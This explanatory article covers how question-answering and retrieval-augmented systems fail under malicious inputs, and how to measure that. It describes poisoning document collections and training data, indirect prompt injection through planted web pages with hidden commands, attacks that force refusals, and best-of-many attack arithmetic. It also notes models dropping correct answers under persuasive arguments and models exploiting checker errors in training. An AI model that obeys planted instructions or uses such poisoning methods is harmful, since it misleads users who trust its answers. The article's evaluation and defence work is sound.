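# Robust and Weak Question-Answering Systems: Judging How They Hold Up Against Malicious Inputs

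## Question-answering systems and the inputs an attacker can reach

A question-answering (QA) system is software that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. BASEBALL, a program from 1961, answered questions about Major League games, and LUNAR, demonstrated in 1971, answered questions about the rocks that the Apollo missions brought back. Each program relied on data that experts had written by hand and could answer questions only on its own subject. Current systems accept questions on almost anything. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. QA systems now include chatbots, when people use them to find something out, and the written summaries above many search results.

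Many people rely on such answers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search, has passed 1 billion, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares First AI Mode Usage Data After One Year* (2026).

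Much of the text that shapes a question-answering system's answers comes from strangers, some of whom have reasons to manipulate those answers. A malicious input is text that someone chose or placed to make the system answer wrongly or not at all. What an attacker can choose or place depends on where the system gets its answers.

### Four places an answer can come from

In the simplest setup, the system receives a passage along with the question. Researchers call this task reading comprehension. The standard test of it is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a stretch of text in the passage. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks when it expires is using a system of this kind.

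A system can also answer from what its model memorised in training, reading only the question. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared this to a closed-book exam. They tested models of increasing size on TriviaQA, a set of quiz-league questions. The score rose from 29.1 for the smallest model to 50.1 for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). Extra training on sentences containing names and dates raised the largest model's score to 60.5. But such a model cannot show a source for its answer, its owner cannot directly correct a single fact, and when uncertain it produces a plausible answer that may be wrong.

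*NanoKnow* (2026), a study of a family of small open models, found that every model became much more accurate when given a passage containing the answer. The larger models memorised more, and their relative gain from the passage was smaller.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to the question and a language model answers from them. The documents might come from an encyclopedia, a hospital's guidelines or a company's internal files. Nobody has to find the right passage by hand, and the operator can update the system by changing the documents.

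The fourth kind is the search agent, a language model that runs its own searches of the open web and writes an answer from what it finds. OpenAI's developer guide distinguishes this "agentic search" from a quick lookup, in which the model passes on what the search tool returns.

Real products combine these kinds of QA system. ChatGPT can answer from memory, but it may also search the web on its own when a question seems to need current information, as OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains. The kind of system, and therefore the set of people who can interfere with it, can change from one question to the next.

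### One question through a retrieval system

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that gave RAG its name. Its language model had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the steps have changed little. Lewis and colleagues asked it questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?"

The system needs an index before it can take questions. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. They ran each chunk through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for chunks about similar things.

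When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into numbers too. This is the query. The search step compares the query with the chunks, and the ranking step keeps those that score highest. Lewis and colleagues kept 5 or 10 per question while they trained the system, and set the number separately for answering. The generator, meaning the language model that writes the answer, then reads the question joined to the retrieved text. In one version of the design it works out how likely each possible answer is given each passage, and adds up the results:

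*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *z* is a retrieved passage. The sum runs over the passages the retriever selected. The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage, and the second is the probability that the generator outputs the answer when given that passage.

Suppose the system retrieves two passages about Peru, a false one with weight 0.6 and a true one with weight 0.4, and the generator gives 0.9 to whichever name it reads and 0 to the other. The false name then scores 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9) and the true one 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9). The calculation doesn't check whether either passage is true. The retriever measures only how well a passage matches the question, and a false passage can match very well. An attacker who plants a false passage therefore has to get it retrieved and get the generator to use it.

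The last step in most products is a citation, which links to a page that is supposed to support the answer. OpenAI warns that its citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and check. Even an accurate citation only identifies where a statement came from, and the page itself may be false.

Lewis and colleagues tested how closely a system's answers follow its documents. They built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and asked about 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With the matching index, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's index, it correctly named 12% and 4%. They presented this as an advantage, since an operator can update the system without retraining it, and described its memory as "human-writable". An attacker who gets access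 can also change that memory. The figures don't predict how often an attack would work, though, because the experiment replaced the whole index and used no deliberately false text, whereas an attacker would more likely add a few false passages to millions of honest ones.

With web search, the system first writes its own search queries. In an example from OpenAI, a researcher asks about cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. ChatGPT might first rewrite the question as a query about CCR8 drug development, look at the results, and then send a narrower query about a particular compound and a conference. Google describes a similar process called "query fan-out", in which a question about a lawn full of weeds also triggers searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. A page can therefore get into an answer by ranking well for a query the user never typed. When later queries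 depend on earlier results, whoever wrote the earlier pages also has some influence over what the system searches for next.

### Who can write to each input

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, summarizes the process as *y* = *F*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*), *P*). The generator *F* produces the answer *y* from the question *q*, the documents that the retriever *R* picks out of the collection *D*, and the operator's standing instructions *P*. The formula shows most of the routes open to an attacker. The main exceptions are the earlier conversation and the training data that shaped *F* and *R*.

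| Input | Who can write to it | What interference looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The person asking, and anyone whose wording that person copies | Small changes of wording that a human reader would hardly notice |
| Earlier conversation and saved memory | The person asking, the system itself, and the authors of anything it has already read | A planted record that steers later searches |
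| A supplied passage | Whoever wrote, edited or sent the document | A false sentence in a report that the user uploads in good faith |
| The collection or the web | Anyone allowed to add or edit documents; on the web, anyone with a site | A page written to come up when people ask a particular question |
| Training data | Publishers of pages that developers collect, and people who supply examples or ratings | False material that the model absorbs in training |

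Research on QA attacks long focused on the question and the supplied passage. In their survey of that work, *From text to multimodal*, Yigit and Amasyali (2024) describe malicious inputs mostly as subtle changes to the original question. They list two main effects, lower accuracy and different answers to questions that mean the same thing.

The conversation is an input that is easy to overlook. If a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, a later request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan ones there. This is helpful when the stored facts came from the user, but *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several attacks that plant records in a system's memory to change what it later retrieves or does.

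An attacker's access to the document collection depends on who can add or change documents. A hospital can limit editing of its guidelines to a few people, but the web has no such restriction. A site becomes eligible for ChatGPT's search results by letting OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages, read it. Google requires that a page be in its search index and eligible to appear with a preview, and that the site be included in its AI search features. Neither company guarantees a place in the results, and Google treats pages produced in bulk to manipulate its AI responses as spam. Because an attacker can easily publish on the web, the ranking and spam systems are the main defense on this route.

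Poisoning means placing false or misleading text where a system will later retrieve it or a developer will train on it. Poisoning training data takes longer, because the text has to be in place before the developer collects it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes one method, in which an attacker buys expired web addresses that appear in a published list of training pages and puts new content there. Systems that keep learning from their users are faster to corrupt. For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter less than a day after launching it in 2016.

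Researchers have studied some of these routes more than others. Xu and colleagues classified 64 attack papers. In 42 of them, the attack begins by planting material in the collection before retrieval. In five, the attack tampers with the retrieval step, and in one it works mainly through text the system has already retrieved. The other 16 cover attempts to extract private information, which is a different problem from making a system answer wrongly. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they are weak evidence of how often each attack happens outside the laboratory.

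### The attacker is often someone else

An attacker can type malicious input directly into a QA system. Security researchers call this direct prompt injection when the input tries to override the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, as *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes, the malicious instructions are in a web page, log or other document, and the retrieval system passes them to the model. False information planted in these documents reaches the model the same way, so the attacker, as Xu and colleagues write, "need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt".

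The person asking about Peru may have typed an ordinary question. Somebody else wrote the page, perhaps months earlier, without knowing who would ask. Vassilev and colleagues note that indirect attacks often harm the system's main user. That user may not notice anything odd. An operator can't solve the problem by screening questions or banning suspicious accounts, because the user has done nothing wrong and the question is harmless.

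### Wrong answers and missing answers

Security specialists classify attacks by the property the attacker wants to break. An attack on integrity makes the system produce content the attacker has chosen, or at least something false. An attack on availability stops the system from answering legitimate questions. Xu and colleagues list several availability attacks in which planted documents cause a RAG system to refuse to answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe others in which the attacker uses planted text to forbid the model from using its search tool, or to give it a long task to finish before answering the question.

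Availability is a lesser concern for idle questions, but it matters when someone gains from the system's silence. A company that doesn't want people to learn about a product recall, for example, benefits if the system declines to discuss it, and users may mistake the refusal for caution.

A planted document can do damage through false evidence or hidden instructions. False evidence is an untrue claim, such as a wrong date, an invented study, or a name that doesn't belong. It works if the model accepts it, and it might well fool a human reader too. A hidden instruction is a command addressed to the model, such as an order to recommend a certain shop whatever the user asked. A person reading the page would find it strange, if it were visible at all. It can work on a language model because the model receives documents and commands as one run of text, with no reliable mark to show which words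 it should obey. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that someone has typed into a form meant for data.

A filter that catches every command in every document would still let through a paragraph that names the wrong president. Xu and colleagues likewise write that detecting prompt injection does not by itself prevent poisoning of the collection. A single document can contain both commands and false information.

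A single question can have four outcomes, whichever method the attacker uses. Suppose someone has planted a page that names a defeated candidate as president of Peru, and a user asks who holds the office.

- The system names the real president. This is a correct answer.
- It declines to answer, or says that the evidence is insufficient. This is an abstention.
- It names the defeated candidate, which is the attacker's answer.
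- It names somebody else, perhaps the previous president. This is some other wrong answer.

Which of these outcomes counts as a success depends on the attacker's goal. Someone promoting the defeated candidate needs the third, someone who only wants the system to be unreliable will settle for the third or the fourth, and someone attacking availability wants the second. A plain accuracy score does not distinguish between the last three, although a user who gets an abstention at least knows to look elsewhere.

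The fourth outcome is the hardest to interpret because a system can name the previous president even without an attack. Long answers also complicate scoring. A three-paragraph answer about Peruvian politics may name the right president but give the wrong election date, so the scorer has to decide beforehand which claim to judge.

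## What makes a system robust or weak

The usual score for a question-answering system is its average result over a large set of questions. A system with a high average can still fail on most of the same questions once somebody tampers with the input. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) defines a second score for systems under attack, and two conditions that an attack must meet for that score to be meaningful.

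### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Jia and Liang studied systems that answer from a supplied passage. They define standard accuracy as

Acc(*f*) = (1 / |*D*|) Σ *v*((*p*, *q*, *a*), *f*)

Here *f* is the system and *D* is the test set, which contains |*D*| examples. Each example has a passage *p*, a question *q* and a true answer *a*. The function *v* scores the system's answer against the true one, and the sum runs over all the examples. For *v* they used the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the true answer is "12 March" and the system returns "Friday 12 March", it scores 0.8 because it found both correct words but added an extra one. If *v* can only be 1 or 0, the formula gives clean accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly when nobody has tampered with the inputs.

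Adversarial accuracy adds one element:

Adv(*f*) = (1 / |*D*|) Σ *v*(*A*(*p*, *q*, *a*, *f*), *f*)

*A* is the adversary, a procedure that takes an example and returns an altered one, (*p*′, *q*′, *a*′). The system *f* appears inside the brackets because the adversary may test it before choosing an alteration. When *v* is always either 1 or 0, the formula gives accuracy under attack. In Jia and Liang's own experiment, misleading sentences cut the average score of sixteen systems from 75% to 36%.

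The altered example must be valid, meaning that a human would judge *a*′ to be the correct answer to *q*′ given *p*′. It must also be "close" to the original, though Jia and Liang leave open what counts as close. Suppose the passage is the contract that expires on 12 March, and an attacker adds a sentence about a different lease that runs until 1 June. A careful reader still answers 12 March, so a system that answers 1 June has made a mistake. If the attacker removes the date instead, nobody could answer, so the system's failure isn't evidence of weakness. Closeness rules out swapping the contract for a longer and harder one, which would lower the score without any deception.

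Testers can check that altered examples are still valid by showing them to people. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, asked paid annotators to answer 50 questions from each of four attacked test sets, or to mark any that the attack had spoiled as "unanswerable". The annotators judged 98% to 100% of the questions answerable. The test used four kinds of attack because a system may withstand one and fail another. BERT, a language model from 2018, lost 63% of its accuracy to misleading sentences and 52% to new wrong multiple-choice options. ALBERT, from 2019, lost less to the misleading sentences (20%) than to the new options (40%).

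Adversarial accuracy is therefore only as demanding as the adversary. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a stricter definition, which takes the worst alteration the rules allow:

E [ max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ], over all *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε

In this formula, *x* is the original input, *x*′ is an altered one and *y* is the correct output. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the output gets worse. The distance *d* measures how far the altered input is from the original, and ε is the limit on that distance. For each example, the formula takes the largest loss that any permitted change can cause, and E averages those losses over the examples. There are usually too many possible changes to compute the maximum, so testers try the attacks they can think of and keep the worst result. The accuracy they measure therefore tends to be higher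 than the system's accuracy in the true worst case.

### When the evidence would fool a person too

Now suppose the attacker edits the contract itself, changing 12 March to 1 June. A human who reads only the altered contract will answer 1 June. That is now the correct answer under Jia and Liang's first condition, so a system that gives it has read the passage correctly, but the user still misses the deadline.

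In reading comprehension, the correct answer is the one the passage supports. But someone who asks a search agent who holds an office wants to know who really holds it, even if a web page names someone else. A test with false evidence therefore has to take the true answer from a source the attacker can't alter. That answer stays correct whatever the attacker plants, but unlike in reading comprehension, this doesn't guarantee that a careful reader could have found it. If every available document names the wrong person, a human relying only on those documents will probably be wrong too.

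Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, shows how much of this kind of failure can come from a system's instructions. The experiment used 37 questions and one small model (8 billion parameters). After the system retrieved passages, Fasolino altered names and numbers in them or inserted negations. The operator's instructions told the model to answer only from the supplied passages. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. With three true but irrelevant passages and the usual instruction, it abstained in all 147 runs. The model could often have answered correctly from memory, but it followed the instruction not to, so it did not use what it had learned to counter false passages. The questions concerned well-known people and places, and a model could not fall back on memory for facts it had never learned.

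It seems best to test both people and the system on the attacked material and record who is fooled. If a false passage fools only the system, the system's reading comprehension is poor. If it fools both, better reading won't help much, and the operator needs more independent sources or a rule that the system abstains when it has only one. The user gets a wrong answer in both cases, so both should count as errors in the accuracy figure.

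### Two opposite weaknesses

Jia and Liang distinguish two ways a system can fail. It is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the meaning of the input has not changed, and overstable if it keeps its answer when a change in meaning should have altered it.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured oversensitivity by rewording questions on facts and mathematics without changing their meaning. They tested 13 models, though newer ones have since overtaken even the newest of these. For up to 23% of the questions, a right answer became wrong or a wrong one became right. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy typically moved by only 0 to 5 points.

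Faghih and colleagues also counted a question as reliably answered only if the model answered every wording of it correctly. The share of questions that pass this test is the model's accuracy under attack when the attacker can only choose among those wordings. The researchers did not choose the wordings to cause errors, so an attacker who could search for wordings that do would presumably lower accuracy further.

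Added arguments can have the same effect as rewording. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models by showing them a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Choosing the most effective argument for each question raised the rate by up to 23.6 percentage points, so results from an average attack can understate the effect of a well-chosen one.

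Overstability is easier to overlook because an answer that never changes looks reliable. Jia and Liang's attack exploits it. In their example, a passage says that Nikola Tesla moved to Prague in 1880, and an added sentence says that someone called Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881. A system that answers "Chicago" has treated the added sentence as if it were about Tesla. It would give the same answer whether the sentence named Tesla or Tadakatsu, although only a sentence about Tesla would be relevant to the question.

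Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models for overstability without an attacker. They wrote pairs of questions in which one patient detail, such as age or kidney function, determined whether a safety warning applied. Average accuracy was 63.6% on ordinary questions and 45.1% on the paired ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both questions right in only 48.3% of the pairs. Models often kept a warning after the reason for it was gone, even when their written explanation acknowledged the change. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem using 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Models released between October 2024 and May 2025 were nearly perfect on the originals but often repeated the well-known solution after a change had made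 it wrong.

A test that uses only harmless rewordings would give full marks for consistency to a system that ignored its input. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, describe a score that catches this:

*S* = ½ *C* + ½ (1 − *K*)

*C* is the share of answers that change after an edit to the clinical evidence, and *K* is the share that change after an edit that leaves that evidence unchanged. A system that always or never changes its answer scores 0.5. All the open models in the study's main comparison scored close to 0.5. However, two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was often reasonable. A fair test of overstability needs edits that change the right answer, such as those in Hou and colleagues' pairs.

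Making a model less sensitive to small changes in its input may make it more likely to miss changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed this effect in image classifiers. Some of the classifiers were mathematically guaranteed to give the same output for any change below a certain size, but some changes below that size made people see the image as something else. The experiments were on images, but a QA system trained to ignore small edits could plausibly learn to ignore the word "not".

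### A claim of robustness needs a threat model

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that robustness is a relation with several parts. A claim that a system is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what has to stay stable, such as the accuracy of the answers, and what changes, such as the documents. It also has to specify how large the changes may be and how much instability is acceptable. A tool that supports clinical decisions should have a smaller tolerance for error than a filter for emails from fraudulent publishers.

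When an attacker makes the changes, a claim of robustness needs a threat model. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It should also cover the attacker's resources. Without these assumptions, the claim may be trivially false, since an attacker with unlimited access can replace every document, or impossible to refute, since the operator can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues also advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, because such details rarely stay secret.

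Two studies of retrieval systems make very different assumptions about the attacker. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker knows the exact questions and can add one document for each, so an attack on 100 questions puts 100 documents into the collection. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker doesn't know the questions or even their topics, and can add only one document in total. Neither attacker can see inside the language model. Because the tests pose different problems, a system that lets through 10% of the attacks in the first setting isn't necessarily safer than one that lets through 20% in the second. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the same point about attack success rates in general.

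A complete claim might look like this one, for an invented hospital assistant that answers staff questions about drug doses from a collection of 4,000 documents:

> The attacker wants the assistant to give a particular wrong dose. They know which questions staff will ask, which models the hospital uses and how its defenses work. They can add up to three documents to the collection, but can't edit or delete the others, reword the questions or change the hospital's instructions. They can try out 100 versions of each document on their own copy of the system. Whatever documents such an attacker adds, the assistant gives the dose in the current national guideline for at least 85% of the questions, and the attacker's dose for at most 1%. Without an attack, it gives the right dose for 92%.

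Anyone can refute this claim by finding three documents that push the results past the stated limits. The claim does not cover an employee who rewrites the guideline itself. Carlini and colleagues would consider demonstrating that attack useful research, because it shows that the claim may have little practical value, but they would not count it as breaking the defense.

The claim also leaves 14% of the questions for abstentions and other wrong answers, and a hospital would want to know how many of each to expect. And it covers only targeted attacks. Tran and colleagues distinguish these from untargeted attacks, which lower reliability across many questions without aiming for any particular answer. An attacker who wanted to make the assistant useless might behave quite differently, and the hospital would need a second claim to cover that case.

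### Four measures on three systems

Even with an agreed threat model, the choice of measure can decide which system looks best. Suppose three hypothetical systems face the same attack on the same questions. System A answers 95% correctly without the attack and 40% under it. System B scores 85% and 80%. System C never gives the attacker's answer, but it abstains so often that it scores 60% and 20%.

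| Measure | A | B | C | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 40% | 80% | 20% | Right answers despite interference | Whether the other answers were wrong or were abstentions |
| Drop from clean accuracy | 55 points | 5 points | 40 points | Results that stay the same | Whether they were any good to begin with |
| Attack success rate | At most 60% | At most 20% | 0% | Denying the attacker a chosen answer | Other wrong answers, and lost right ones |
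| Certificate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Proof against every attack within a limit | Attacks beyond the limit, and whether the answer is right |

Ranking the systems by accuracy under attack puts B first, which is sensible for most purposes. But A is more accurate overall if fewer than one question in five is attacked. If a share *s* of all questions is attacked, A's overall accuracy is 95 − 55*s* percent and B's is 85 − 5*s* percent, and the two are equal at *s* = 0.2. This calculation treats all questions as equally important, but attackers will target the ones where a wrong answer benefits them.

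B also does best on the drop from clean accuracy, but a system can have a small drop because its clean accuracy was already low. Among Hou and colleagues' 28 models, a small medical model had the smallest gap between ordinary and linked questions, scoring 37.7% and 33.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell much further, from 87.7% to 69.9%, but was still about twice as accurate. Which system does worst also depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a share of starting accuracy, which Si and colleagues reported. A loses the most points, 55 against C's 40, but C loses the largest share, 67% against A's 58%.

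C's attack success rate is zero. For A and B, the accuracy figures give only an upper limit on that rate, because a system can miss a question without giving the attacker's answer. The gap between lost accuracy and attack success can be large. When Fasolino altered all three retrieved passages, the model lost 72% of the answers it had previously got right, but the planted content appeared in only 15.2% of its answers. It abstained in 62.9%. Abstaining did not always mean that the model had resisted the attack. Across the whole experiment, 57.6% of the answers that contained planted content also declined to commit, typically by repeating the false detail and then calling the evidence insufficient.

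C's perfect score matters little if an attacker wants the system to abstain. If all of C's missing answers are abstentions, an attack doubles its abstentions from 40% of questions to 80%. Against an attacker who wants a false answer, C may be the right choice if errors are dangerous enough. If B's misses under attack are all wrong answers, C is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good.

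Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets and on who judges the result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines both problems in attacks that try to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, but the same arithmetic applies to planted answers. If each try has a 1% chance of working, an attacker with 392 tries will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. One published comparison reported an 89% success rate for one attack, counting the best of 392 responses, and 31% for its rival, counting a single response. The paper also gives an example in which an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two systems. A judge that labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly can still report success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, if it more often mistakes failures for successes on the first system and successes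 for failures on the second.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given answer. Suppose B has certificates against one added document for correct answers to 55% of the questions. Its accuracy then can't fall below 55% under any attack of that kind. The 80% is only its accuracy against the attacks that somebody tried, so its accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the two figures. The limit a certificate covers can be small. The defense in *PRA-RAG* (2026) relies on groups of untouched passages outnumbering the other groups. By its formula, a system that retrieves ten passages and uses groups of three has a guarantee against one poisoned passage but not against two. A certificate can also protect a wrong answer, and a system that always abstained would qualify for one on every question.

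### Does safety require worst-case robustness?

Researchers disagree about how well a safe system must withstand the worst input anyone could find. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety from security with the example of a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking. On that view, a system could be safe enough for ordinary use and still be insecure.

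Worst-case testing is useful even when no one is attacking the system, because random tests can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search might find it, and if a capable searcher finds nothing, that is decent evidence that the system won't fail by accident.

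*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that training can expose a model's weaknesses even without a human attacker. Developers often use one AI model to train or check another. The model in training is rewarded for whatever the checker accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. FAR.AI doubts that making models more capable will be enough to solve the problem. Its researchers built an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, and building it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

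The usual reply is that people are not robust in this sense either. They fall for scams and misleading arguments, yet most still act sensibly, partly because they avoid situations where they expect someone to fool them. On this view, a flaw that only a very unusual input can trigger does little harm if nobody is looking for such inputs. Carlini and colleagues note that people under time pressure seem vulnerable to some altered images, but call the gap between humans and machines "astonishingly large". FAR.AI allows that people may have similar weaknesses that are harder to find, since experiments on humans are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain the way an attacker can inspect a model.

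The reply is a good answer to the demand that a system withstand every possible input, because no reader, human or machine, can get the right answer from entirely false evidence unless they already know it. It is less reassuring for a system that reads the open web, where somebody may well be looking for inputs that fool the system and the user cannot avoid them. A page that fools a popular system can also mislead everyone who asks it the same question, whereas a trick that fools one person may not fool another.

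FAR.AI would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could permanently trick AI systems into handing over 10% more in a trade. A QA system can have a similar standard, short of perfection. The hospital might accept that an attacker can make its assistant abstain on some questions or get a manufacturer's name wrong, as long as no attack within the threat model can make it answer with a lethal dose.

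## Telling attack failures from ordinary errors

Without an attack, the hypothetical hospital assistant gives the right dose for 92% of questions. The other 8% are ordinary errors and abstentions. If a tester adds false documents and the assistant then misses 14%, the documents account for about six percentage points of that, because the assistant would have missed the other eight anyway. A tester who skips this comparison blames the attacker for all 14. An operator who is used to some wrong answers may make the opposite mistake and dismiss one caused by the attack as an ordinary error.

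### The average input and the worst one

One flaw can produce both kinds of failure. If a system misreads a certain phrasing, ordinary users run into the problem as often as they happen to use that phrasing, whereas an attacker can look for it and then use nothing else. The difference is one of selection. For a single question, it looks like this:

Ordinary error = Σ *p*(*w*) · *e*(*w*)

Error under attack = max *e*(*w*)

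Here *w* is a wording of the question, and *p*(*w*) is the share of users who word it that way. *e*(*w*) is 1 if the system answers that wording wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The sum and the maximum run over all the wordings that the threat model allows. The maximum, which is Carlini and colleagues' worst-case measure applied to one question, is 1 if any allowed wording fails, however few people would use it. The same formulas work for documents if *w* stands for a version of the collection.

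Suppose that 2% of the permitted rewordings break a particular answer, and that users choose among the rewordings at random. The ordinary error for that question is 2%. An attacker who makes *n* independent tries finds a break with probability

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 2% chance of working, an attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 tries, about 64% in 50, and 99% in 228. The attacker has to see the answers to know when a try has worked, which is easy with a public chatbot and harder with a hospital's internal one.

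This calculation assumes that every question has some bad wordings. A system could have the same 2% ordinary error rate because it gets two out of 100 questions wrong however they are worded, and never fails on the other 98. Trying fifty wordings of each question would then gain the attacker nothing. So a tester can't work out the error rate under attack from the ordinary error rate, and has to search for bad inputs as an attacker would.

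A real attacker can also direct the search instead of trying changes at random. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, compared undirected and directed changes to passages, using long-outdated reading-comprehension systems. Paraphrasing the passages with software did not raise errors much. They then identified the words in each passage that the system relied on most and had the software avoid them. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, this cut the F1 score from 89.96 to 84.55. Choosing the words required only the system's answers and its confidence in them.

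Some of that drop may come from passages that lost meaning when they were rewritten. In one example, the question is who led the Denver Broncos with 105 receptions. The original passage names Demaryius Thomas and gives the figure, but the rewritten one leaves the figure out. The system then names another player, but a person could no longer answer the question with confidence from the text either. Human readers judged that only 83% of even the undirected paraphrases kept the original meaning.

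### What else the attacker chooses

An attacker with a particular goal wants one specific wrong answer, while ordinary errors vary. A system asked about a drug dose might mistakenly give last year's figure, the children's dose or the wrong units, but an attacker who wants staff to give a particular overdose needs that exact figure. Testers can therefore write down the attacker's answer in advance and count how often it appears. A system will rarely give that exact answer to an open question by accident. But a question with four options has only three wrong answers, so a system that errs at random will choose the attacker's answer in a third of its errors.

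Attacks can also affect everyone who asks the same question. Suppose 1,000 staff ask about a drug's dose in a year. If the system fails on 2% of wordings, about 20 of them get a wrong dose. If a planted document overrides the true guideline, all 1,000 may get the same wrong dose. But some ordinary errors are just as widespread. A model that learned a wrong date in training will repeat it to anyone who asks, so the number of people affected doesn't prove that someone intended the error.

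The third difference appears after a repair. A developer who corrects an ordinary error can usually expect the error rate to fall and stay down, because ordinary users, unlike attackers, don't look for whatever still fails. If a repair halves the share of bad rewordings of a question from 2% to 1%, ordinary errors on that question also halve. But an attacker with 50 tries still succeeds about 39% of the time, and one with 100 tries succeeds about 63% of the time, roughly the same as with 50 tries before the repair.

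### Measuring the ordinary baseline

To measure ordinary errors, a tester can sample questions from real use, preserving the users' wording and the mix of questions they ask. If errors are rare, the sample has to be large, because a system that gets 1% of questions wrong still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 in a row correctly.

Much of the baseline depends on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent firm that compares AI models, measures this with hard factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm defines a "hallucination rate" as

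incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Around the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. A year earlier, on an older version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The two versions use different questions, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real change in behavior.

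A model with high accuracy can still guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's net score, which rewards correct answers, penalizes incorrect ones and ignores abstentions. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, Fable 5.1 answered 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 70%. The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. By these estimates, Fable 5.1 was wrong more than four times as often as Carbon. On questions this hard, a wrong answer from Fable 5.1 during an attack would be weak evidence that the attack had worked, because the model gives so many wrong answers when it isn't under attack. A wrong answer from Carbon would be stronger evidence, because it normally gives fewer.

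These rates don't transfer to easier questions or to systems that look things up. A tester needs a baseline measured on the same questions, documents and instructions that the attack will use.

Users can also lower a system's accuracy without meaning to. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a short description of the person asking before factual questions whose answers don't depend on who asks. They tested six models, all since superseded, on five sets of questions. Some descriptions, such as a trainee in the same field, fitted the question. They picked others, such as an aspiring shipbroker, at random from a large collection. Each model also answered the questions with no description.

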